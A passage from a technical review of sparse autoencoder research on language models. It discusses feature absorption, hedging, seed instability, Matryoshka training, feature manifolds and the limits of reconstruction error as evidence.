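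Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training small autoencoders on artificial data with four features. When the features were independent, each got its own latent. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the child's latent represented both, and the parent's latent did not fire when the child was present. The other two features still had their own latents. Absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied, or when the child appeared without the parent 5 per cent of the time. In those cases the parent's latent still fired when the child was present, but more weakly.

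The team looked for absorption in a language model using a property with known answers, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name first letters and recorded its activations at each word. They trained a linear probe for each letter, using labelled examples to find the direction that best predicts the answer. They then looked for the matching latent in each of the Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionaries with 16k or 65k latents. None of the dictionaries classified words as well as the probes. The letter latents in the sparsest dictionaries rarely fired on a wrong word but missed many right ones, while those in the least sparse dictionaries missed few right words but often fired on wrong ones.

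One latent in a 16k dictionary for layer 3 fired on most words that start with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Another latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This is about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

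Interventions showed that the model relied on this contribution. Switching off the "short" latent cut the model's score for the letter S, relative to the other letters, by more than 6 units. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, switching that latent off no longer made a significant difference.

They defined the absorption rate as the share of words, among those a probe classifies correctly, on which none of a letter's own latents activate and one other latent supplies the letter information instead. Average rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. They found some absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ReLU and TopK ones they had trained on other models. They consider the rate an underestimate because it misses cases in which several latents together supply the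 information. Shi and colleagues caution that the rate depends on three cutoffs set by hand, that no one has estimated its false positives, and that the tests cover only spelling. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

In the "short" example, absorption still leaves two latents for two features, but neither latent fires or writes as you would expect from its label. A dictionary could therefore have the right number of latents and still not match the features.

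### Hedging

When a dictionary has too few latents, correlated features end up mixed together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect feature hedging and traced it to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

The parent and child from the absorption example show how it works if the dictionary has room for only one latent. Suppose that this latent reads and writes along a single direction of length one, with no offset. If it points exactly at the parent, it misses the child on 2 per cent of tokens, and the expected squared error is 0.02. If it instead tilts by an angle θ towards the child, the error is

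0.08 sin²θ + 0.02(1 − sin 2θ)

The first term is the error the tilt causes when only the parent is on, and the second is the error when both are on. The total is lowest when tan 2θ = 0.5, or at about 13 degrees. The best latent is therefore 0.97w₁ + 0.23w₂, with an error of 0.0153, 24 per cent lower than that of a clean parent latent. It is active on the same 10 per cent of tokens as the clean latent, so a stronger sparsity penalty would not obviously correct the tilt.

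The experiments agree with this calculation. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained a one-latent autoencoder on a parent and child with the same one-in-five ratio, and the child's share of the latent was about a quarter of the parent's. The latent also mixed two features without a hierarchy if they tended to occur together, although a strong enough sparsity penalty could prevent this. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty didn't help. With a latent for each feature, the autoencoder learned both correlated features without mixing them.

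For language models, the researchers measured hedging by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continuing the training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones captured, training should remove those parts and shift the old directions along the new ones. The researchers compared this shift with the shift along random directions, using an identical dictionary without the extra latents as a control. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It declined with width but was still present at 65,536 latents, the widest they tested. When they added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, it came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new direction was one for "rel", the piece of web-page code that introduces such links.

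Shi and colleagues note that a mixed latent may not be an error. The language model may itself merge correlated features, and the latent would then describe the model correctly. The researchers can tell whether a mixture is an error in the artificial examples, because they know the features, but not in the experiment on Gemma.

Hedging makes the number of latents an underestimate of the number of features, while splitting and composition make it an overestimate. These errors could partly cancel, but nobody knows how large any of them is in a given dictionary. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging and increases absorption.

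### Comparing a narrow dictionary with a wide one

The extra latents in a wider dictionary may capture information that a narrower one lacks, or they may only divide the same information differently. Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to tell these cases apart. They add the contribution of one latent from the wide dictionary to the narrow dictionary's reconstruction and check whether the error falls or rises. If it falls, the latent adds new information. If it rises, the narrow dictionary already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

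Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers instead compared each latent in the wide dictionary with the most similar direction in the narrow one. In GPT‑2 small, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the narrow dictionary tended to reduce the error, and the rest tended to increase it, so the researchers used 0.7 as the threshold.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 (43 per cent) fell below the similarity threshold when compared with the 768-latent dictionary, and so counted as new. One was for the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the new latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10 per cent. Going all the way from 768 to 1,536 latents cuts the error by 18 per cent, from 2.72 to 2.22, so new information accounts for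 roughly half of the improvement. This split is approximate because adding latents also raises the number active on each token.

The other latents in the larger dictionary mostly re-divide information that the smaller dictionary already captures. To include them without duplication, the researchers grouped each with similar latents in the smaller dictionary and swapped whole groups. A group could contain one old latent and several new ones, which is splitting. Some new latents also resembled several old ones, as composition would predict. Swapping usually reduced the number of latents active per token and, on average, the error. By adding new latents and then swapping groups, the researchers moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288.

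The exact share of new latents depends on the similarity cutoff, however. Shi and colleagues note that similarity varies continuously. Leask and colleagues had to lower the cutoff to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

They then tested whether the latents of a wide dictionary can be broken down further. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of one GPT‑2 dictionary instead of on activations. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the directions.

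Many of the decompositions were easy to interpret. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E, and one for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT‑4o-mini had to pick the right latent from five using only descriptions of its active meta-latents. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of a similar size. When the team replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

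This is good evidence that wide dictionaries contain many directions that are roughly sums of coarser ones, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" is not a feature. A model might represent and use Einstein as a unit while giving it a direction close to those of scientists and Germans, because similar concepts call for similar predictions. The meta-autoencoder does not use the model's activations, and it leaves almost 45 per cent of the variance unexplained. Shi and colleagues also point out that Leask and colleagues did not test the decompositions with interventions.

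### Two runs that differ only in their random seed

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a dictionary recovered a fixed list of features, two runs with different seeds should learn the same latents in a different order.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same text in the same order. They paired the latents across the two dictionaries to maximise average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

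Agreement between runs fell as the dictionaries got wider and as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted very well when it fired, but its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. After nine runs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the others.

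Pooling the dictionaries therefore gives a larger count than any one of them. Because 58 per cent of latents are unshared, the two Pythia runs together contain about 52,000 distinct latents, although each dictionary holds only 32,768. Adding more runs would raise the total further.

Agreement can be much higher in other settings. Leask and colleagues found that 94 per cent of the latents in one GPT‑2 dictionary had a close match in another dictionary of the same size. Those dictionaries were narrower and used an L1 penalty, and the test compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty agree more than TopK ones.

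Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each individual latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT‑2. A latent counted as reappearing in another run if any decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. The distribution was lopsided, with many latents found in nearly every run and a smaller group found in almost none. The balance depended on the type of autoencoder:

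| Autoencoder | Average latents active | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned cutoff for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained at several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

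The ReLU dictionaries were the most consistent but had the worst reconstructions at a similar sparsity. More training improved consistency only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of the latents in the main TopK setting were still unstable, meaning they reappeared in 5 per cent of runs or fewer.

The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones and responded more to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. To allow for the unstable latents' lower firing rate, the researchers switched off four of them for every stable one. Switching off the stable latents still had a much larger effect on both reconstruction and the model's predictions.

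Together, the unstable latents occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones did, and that part was much the same in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same region but different directions within it, which can also happen when one feature needs several directions. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features had unrestricted directions and 20 others shared a single plane. Latents for the first group reappeared almost every time, and those for the second about a quarter of the time. The test shows that shared planes can cause instability, but not that they cause all of it in GPT‑2.

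Seed agreement is also a useful check on descriptions of latents. When the team trained dictionaries on a GPT‑2 with random weights, automatic descriptions could still score well, but few latents reappeared across runs. Reappearance is therefore better evidence of structure in the trained model than a convincing description is. But a latent that reappears may not represent a single feature, since the same loss could produce the same absorbing or composed latent in every run.

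### Matryoshka training

One response to absorption is to change the loss. Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025 and named after Russian nesting dolls, contain several dictionaries in one. The first m₁ latents have to rebuild the activations by themselves, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the results:

loss = Σ (‖h − ĥₘ‖² + λSₘ), summed over the chosen sizes m

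Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty. General features tend to end up in the small inner dictionaries, because a latent that fires often is more useful there.

The earlier example of a parent and child shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent. If this latent fires whenever the parent is on, the inner dictionary misses only the child, and its error is 0.02. If the latent doesn't fire on the child's tokens, the inner dictionary misses both features there, and its error doubles to 0.04. For a small λ, the added error is larger than the reduction in the sparsity penalty.

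But an inner dictionary is also narrow, so it hedges. In this example, tilting the parent latent towards the child lowers its error from 0.02 to its minimum of 0.0153. In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka training trades one problem for the other. They tried to balance the two by giving the inner dictionaries less weight. With an artificial parent feature and three child features, a weight of 0.25 made the two effects almost cancel and left the latents nearly clean.

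They tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B with nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, training ten runs for each setting. Giving each dictionary about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one worked better than ordinary training or standard Matryoshka training on several measures, including how well a few latents could identify a known concept. Absorption also stayed low. Heavier weights on the smaller dictionaries did better in a test of removing unwanted concepts, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They don't expect one set of weights to remove both problems for every feature.

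Matryoshka training makes the general latents more reliable, but it doesn't determine how many latents there should be. The researcher still has to choose the dictionary sizes, and now chooses five instead of one. Shi and colleagues add that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding a hierarchy in the trained dictionary doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Choosing the sparsity level

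Another response is that researchers have been setting the number of active latents too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this with 50 artificial features whose directions were at right angles to one another but whose activations were correlated. On average, 11 features were active at a time. With an average of 11 active latents, the autoencoder recovered all 50 features. With 18, it recovered many features but mixed others together. With 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

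At the low setting, the mixtures reconstructed the data better than the correct directions did, so learning them was not a failure of training. When the researchers limited a dictionary of the correct directions to 5 active latents, its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary of mixtures. Anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction error would therefore discard the correct one. In a smaller test with five features and two on at a time, the researchers started training from the correct solution but allowed only 1.8 active latents on average, and the latents drifted away from the true features.

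The order of training also mattered. An autoencoder recovered the features when its number of active latents started too high and was lowered to 11, but it kept many of its mixtures when the number started too low and was raised to 11.

Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a language model in advance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the similarity between latents as a guide. Latents that mix the same features have overlapping directions, so the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents should be lowest near the correct setting. In the artificial data, it was lowest at 11 active latents. In Gemma 2 2B, the setting their method selects also gives the best performance at identifying known concepts from a few latents. They conclude that most dictionaries in common use have too few active latents.

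Higher settings should also reduce absorption, since Chanin and colleagues found less of it in less sparse dictionaries. But they don't make dictionaries more consistent. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK runs on GPT‑2, raising k from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable latents from 5.3 to 11.8 per cent. The clean recovery at a setting of 11 also came from a dictionary with one latent for each of the 50 features. To match M to the number of features in a language model, a researcher would already have to know that number.

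## Features that need more than one direction

Splitting, composition, absorption and hedging can all occur when every feature has a single direction, but some features need more than one. If a model places the days of the week around a circle, the feature spans a plane, and a linear readout along any one direction gives the same value at two points of the circle. Researchers use the term "feature manifold" for a feature whose values trace a curve or surface in activation space. Many latents can share one feature manifold, which makes counting even harder.

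### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind with sparse autoencoders. They took dictionaries for GPT‑2 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, and grouped latents whose directions had a high cosine similarity. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at their shape. In GPT‑2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century in others. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

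Two unrelated features can also share a plane, so the team had to define when a feature is truly multi-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into statistically independent parts, as might happen with latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. Otherwise, it is irreducible. Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the team scored how close each group came to meeting them. Of 1,000 groups of GPT‑2 latents, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility.

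The team also tested whether models use the circles. They gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 month questions, while Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. In both models, the researchers then changed the activation's position on the circle to that of another day or month and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they moved the position across a grid of points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer mostly depended on the point's angle. GPT‑2 has the circles too but did no better than guessing, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

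These results are good evidence that the circle matters as a unit in this task. It's less clear that the days form a continuous feature, since most of the points sit in seven clusters with nothing between them. Mistral's representation of "very late on Monday" is closer to Tuesday, though, which supports the continuous reading. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples. Their method may have missed some, or there may not be many.

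### How latents cover a circle

Consider a circle of radius one. Scores can't be negative, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the whole circle with four latents, one pointing each way along two axes, and two of them active at most points. The loss can still fall if it adds more latents. Suppose n latents point in evenly spaced directions and the two nearest ones represent each point. The reconstruction stays exact, and the average L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

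tan(π/n) / (π/n)

If only one latent can be active, each latent covers an arc of the circle. The average squared error is then

½ − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

| Latents on the circle, n | Average penalty with two active | Average error with one active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.006 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 |

Each doubling of n captures about three-quarters of the remaining possible improvement, so some improvement is always left. Covering a manifold with many narrow latents in this way is called tiling. Tiling resembles the splitting of a one-dimensional feature, except that the number of pieces has no natural limit.

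Surfaces with more dimensions take more latents to cover. On a surface with q dimensions, the gaps between n latents shrink as n^(−1/q), so with one active latent the squared error falls as n^(−2/q). That is n^(−2) for a circle (q = 1) but only about n^(−0.3) when q is 7.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle and saw the same pattern. As they added latents, each latent fired on a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly, and it levelled off only after dozens of latents. They were concerned that a dictionary might use its latents to tile common manifolds and leave none for rare features.

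### Sharing latents between features

Michaud and colleagues studied this concern with a model that Brill had proposed for the scaling of neural networks. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy subspaces at right angles. Absorption violates the first assumption and superposition the second, as they acknowledge. Training then reduces to deciding how many latents, nᵢ, each feature should get. Let the i-th most common feature have weight i^−(1+a), and let n latents leave an error of n^(−b) on any feature. The task is to minimise

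total error = Σ i^−(1+a) nᵢ^(−b), with Σ nᵢ = M

At the best allocation, one more latent must reduce the error by the same amount wherever it goes. That reduction is b i^−(1+a) nᵢ^−(1+b), and setting it equal to a constant gives

nᵢ = C i^(−γ), where γ = (1+a)/(1+b)

Let D be the number of features with at least one latent. The allocation falls to about one latent at i = D, so C = D^γ. Adding up the latents then gives

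M = D^γ × Σ i^(−γ), summed from i = 1 to D

If b is smaller than a, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant as D grows. The number of features found is then

D ∝ M^(1/γ) = M^((1+b)/(1+a))

D therefore grows more slowly than M, and the share of latents that represent a new feature tends to zero. If b is larger than a, γ is below 1 and the sum is about D^(1−γ)/(1−γ). This gives D ≈ (1 − γ)M, so the number of features found grows in proportion to dictionary size.

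These results match the paper's derivation, which drops the constants. The cutoff is rough because the formula gives the same error for a feature with one latent as for one with none, but this affects only the constants.

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.5, then γ = 4/3, and a dictionary of a million latents finds on the order of 1,000,000^0.75, or about 32,000, features. Including the constant factor lowers this to about 12,000. The most common feature alone takes up nearly 30 per cent of the latents.

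A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed exactly one latent. With a = 0.5 and b much smaller, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. A short calculation gives a similar number. The dictionary stops adding features when one more latent on the manifold helps as much as one more feature. This happens near D = (M^(1+b)/b)^(1/(1+a)), which is about 2.9 million for b = 0.05.

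### Whether real dictionaries have this problem

Michaud and colleagues measured b by training autoencoders on artificial manifolds. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss fell with an exponent of only about 0.05 as the number of latents grew from 100 to 10,000. An exponent that low would be a problem for almost any plausible a. It is low partly because the measured loss includes the sparsity penalty, which tiling can't reduce to zero.

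When the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, enough for one in each direction along every axis. This case is more realistic, since Engels and colleagues found that the circles in GPT‑2 vary in radius with the strength of the feature, forming something like a cone. Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument that manifolds do not cause a problem in practice.

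A likely explanation is that a ReLU latent uses a fixed cutoff to limit where it fires. Suppose it fires when its readout exceeds 0.9. It then covers points within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1 and within 63 degrees at radius 2, and it never fires at radius 0.5. No single cutoff gives a narrow arc at every radius. The team found the same plateau with JumpReLU, which also uses fixed cutoffs. The plateau may not occur in TopK dictionaries, because TopK has no fixed cutoff and changing the radius doesn't change which scores are highest.

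The value of a is also uncertain. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fired, and found that the rate fell with rank as a power law with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57. They suggested that a might be about 0.5 to 0.7. But the weights in their model fall as i^−(1+a), so these exponents would put a between −0.43 and −0.26. Since b is positive, a would then be smaller than b and the problem would not arise. Neither estimate is reliable, because absorption, composition and tiling all change how often latents fire. The team's other estimate, 0.07 to 0.34, comes from scaling laws for language models, and they call it highly speculative.

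They also looked for signs of tiling in real dictionaries. Latents that tile a manifold densely should have neighbours with nearly the same direction. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such neighbours. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour whose cosine similarity was above 0.97, but in the one dictionary they examined closely, these neighbours were dead. A dictionary of 7,680 latents for the image model InceptionV1 had many more close neighbours, though some may be duplicates.

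This check would miss much of the tiling. A cosine similarity of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees, so a circle needs about 26 latents before any neighbours are that close. In eight dimensions, more than 10,000 directions can fit with no two having a similarity above 0.9. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether b is smaller than a in real autoencoders.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and studied how the dictionaries represent manifolds for concepts such as days, years, colours and temperature. They distinguish three outcomes. A dictionary captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents spans it and represents every point. It shatters the manifold if separate latents cover separate regions. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active and no small group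 is enough to capture the manifold.

They added latents one at a time and measured how much of each manifold the group could reconstruct. On average, reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which points to dilution. Individual latents often responded mainly to a limited range of values, such as one day of the week. On the manifold of calendar years, many latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others represented the decade. In artificial data with 48 known manifolds, TopK dictionaries captured the manifolds best with about four active latents, shattered them with fewer and diluted them with more.

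These findings show that real dictionaries use more latents on a manifold than necessary, but they don't establish the allocation model's prediction that manifolds take up most of a dictionary when b is smaller than a.

### Scaling laws layer by layer

If curved structure affects reconstruction, layers with different geometry should have different scaling curves. Zaher and colleagues tested this across all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. The two main properties they estimated for each layer's activations were intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the activations vary locally. Curvature describes how much worse a flat approximation becomes as it includes more distant neighbours. They compared these properties with the exponent of the joint scaling law at about 50 active latents, fitted without a floor.

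| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in exponent explained by curvature | 98% | 93% |
| Variation in exponent explained by intrinsic dimension | 88% | 81% |
| Prediction of unseen blocks of layers from both properties (R²) | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Best prediction of unseen blocks from depth alone (R²) | −0.29 | 0.18 |

Error fell more slowly with dictionary size in layers with higher curvature or dimension. Geometry and exponents both change smoothly with depth, so the high percentages in the first two rows could partly reflect depth. To check this, the researchers predicted the exponents for whole blocks of layers left out of the fit. The last two rows give the results as R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Geometry predicted these layers much better than depth did. But after the researchers removed a flexible curve in depth from the exponents,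 geometry did not predict the remaining variation.

The link with curvature also seems to come largely from the error floor. The team could fit floors at only six layers, three in each model, and within each model the floor was higher where curvature and dimension were higher. At the three fitted layers of the 2B model, the exponent was nearly constant, at 0.38 to 0.40, with a floor in the fit. Without one, it ranged from 0.23 down to 0.12, because leaving out a high floor lowers the fitted exponent.

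To separate the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds in 128 dimensions and trained TopK dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 latents on each, with 32 latents active at a time. Among the curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82 per cent of the variation in how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature alone explained 9 per cent. Curvature explained 51 per cent of the variation in the error left at the largest size, and intrinsic dimension explained 23 per cent. The dictionaries reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

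The proposed mechanism is that a few active latents span a flat piece of space, and a curved surface bends away from it. This can explain why the error is high at the dictionary sizes people train, but not why it would stay above some minimum at every size, because a dictionary with enough latents could place one arbitrarily close to every point on the surface. The team says extra latents reduce the error only slowly.

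The study covers one model family and only the residual stream. The widest public dictionaries were also trained on only about a quarter of the tokens they would need to converge, by the team's estimate. A more basic problem for counting features is that the geometric measurements describe the whole cloud of activations in a layer, not individual features. If activations are sums of one-dimensional features, with different features active on each token, they form many flat pieces that meet at angles. A wider neighbourhood includes more of these pieces, so the curvature measure would rise even if no feature were curved.

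### Many straight features or a few curved ones

In the allocation model, total error falls as M^(−a) when a is smaller than b and as M^(−b) when b is smaller, so the error curve shows only the smaller exponent. Suppose a researcher measures an exponent of 0.2 in dictionaries of up to a million latents. If every feature needs one latent and a = 0.2, the largest dictionary represents a million features. If features are manifolds with b = 0.2 and a = 1, it represents about 1,000,000^0.6, or 4,000, constants aside. Both cases fit the same error curve, so distinguishing them requires evidence about the latents.

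One source of evidence is which latents persist as dictionaries grow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the view that representations consist of one-dimensional features. They prove that, under this assumption and some conditions on the data, larger dictionaries recover progressively more of the most common features and keep those already found. They tested this prediction on two models that turn a text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in a 4,096-latent dictionary had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary.

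This counts against the idea that larger dictionaries replace everything with finer pieces, but a similarity threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Many latents that tile a circle would pass, since a finer tiling has a latent close to each old one. When Peng and colleagues also required the latents' activations to have a correlation of at least 0.7, 60 to 66 per cent still persisted. This is stronger evidence, because a latent that kept only a third of its old arc would have a correlation of roughly 0.6 with the original and fail the test. The remaining latents could still include some that tile manifolds, and the results may not carry over to the residual stream of a language model.

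Evidence also comes from which latents fire together. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how the latents in each pair affect each other's chance of firing, after accounting for how often each fires and the influence of other latents. Latents should tend to fire together if they jointly capture a manifold and to exclude one another if they tile it. In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, this method clearly separated the three groups, while the cosine similarity that Engels and colleagues had used did not. Applied to a whole dictionary, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

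Seven separate features for the days of the week would also exclude one another, so exclusion alone doesn't prove that there is a manifold. A manifold should also have an order, so that neighbouring latents overlap and the model responds sensibly to positions between them. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from one value to another, the model's answers changed smoothly.

The most direct test of the allocation model would be to count the latents on a known manifold as the dictionary grows. If the manifold needs only a basis, the count should level off at about two latents per dimension. If b is smaller than a, the count should grow in proportion to M. If b is larger than a but finite, the count should grow as M^γ, more slowly than the dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of only two sizes, 8 and 16 times the model's width, which is too narrow a range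 to tell these cases apart.

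## What a low reconstruction error does and does not show

A dictionary with a low reconstruction error can misrepresent a network in two ways. Its latents may not match the network's features, even if they rebuild the activations perfectly. The part of the activations it fails to rebuild may also contain information the network uses. Researchers study the first problem with artificial data and random controls, and the second by splitting the error into parts and adding them back into the model.

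### Perfect reconstruction from the wrong directions

Take two features whose values are never negative and whose directions, w₁ and w₂, are at right angles. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. Another has three latents with the directions

u₁ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2, u₂ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2, u₃ = (w₂ − w₁)/√2

If each latent projects the activation onto its own direction and applies a ReLU, both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, with at most two latents active. Yet every latent in the second dictionary is at least 45 degrees from both features. Because the reconstruction error is zero for both dictionaries, it can't distinguish the correct one from the other.

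An L1 penalty does distinguish the correct directions from the rotated ones, but it can be lower for the rotated ones. When only one feature is on, with a value of 1, the penalty is 1 for the correct directions and 1.41 for the rotated ones. When both are on, as in the earlier example of coloured shapes, the penalty is 2 for the correct directions and 1.41 for the rotated ones. So the rotated directions have the lower average penalty if the features appear together more than about 0.7 times as often as either appears without the other.

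In a more general analysis, *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) showed that if features appear one at a time, the loss is zero exactly when the autoencoder maps every feature direction back to itself. With more latents than features, many sets of weights meet this condition, and some contain none of the true directions. The team demonstrated such a failure in a case with four features.

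They also built a larger benchmark, normally with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is on 1 per cent of the time, so about ten are on at once. The autoencoders have 16,000 latents. The researchers score an autoencoder by finding the latent whose encoder direction best matches each feature. They count the feature as recovered if the inner product, ignoring its sign, exceeds a cutoff of 0.9 or 0.95.

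Standard ReLU autoencoders recovered none of the features at any tested count from 800 to 1,400, and their average best match fell from 0.36 to 0.18 as the count rose. But on the benchmark's usual 1,000 features, TopK, BatchTopK (which limits the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs) and Matryoshka autoencoders each recovered about 84 per cent. The benchmark tables list recovery but not reconstruction error, so they don't show how well the ReLU dictionaries rebuilt the data.

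The proposed remedy is feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some latents towards directions the researcher already knows. It raised recovery of the non-anchor features from 84.9 to 87.6 per cent for TopK and from 84.8 to 89.4 per cent for BatchTopK. The paper lists far larger gains for ReLU autoencoders, including 100 per cent recovery of 800 features, but these can't be right under the stated cutoff. If every feature had passed, the average best match in that run would be above 0.9, but it was 0.44.

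Anchoring also requires some known directions. For the image model CLIP, Tang and colleagues used the average activations of 30 labelled image classes. A researcher could do the same for a few concepts in a language model, but this would not reveal how many other features the model has.

Dictionary size isn't a count of features, even when the autoencoder recovers every feature. With 32 active latents, a TopK autoencoder with 16,000 latents recovered all 1,000 features. The score measures only whether every feature has a matching latent, so the thousands of extra latents don't affect it.

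### A dictionary of exactly the right size

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) matched the dictionary size to the number of features. They generated data from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents, with an average of 20 active. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with it.

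When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent, which the researchers attribute to its strict limit on the number of latents used for each input. The other designs can use more latents on some inputs and fewer on others, which leaves more room for alternative solutions.

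In a second test, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs now had almost the same reconstruction error, each explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. But TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, roughly five times as many as the others, which recovered only 7 to 9 per cent.

Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones, which helps explain the low error. In this test, the most common 8 per cent of features produce about 55 per cent of all feature activity, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features.

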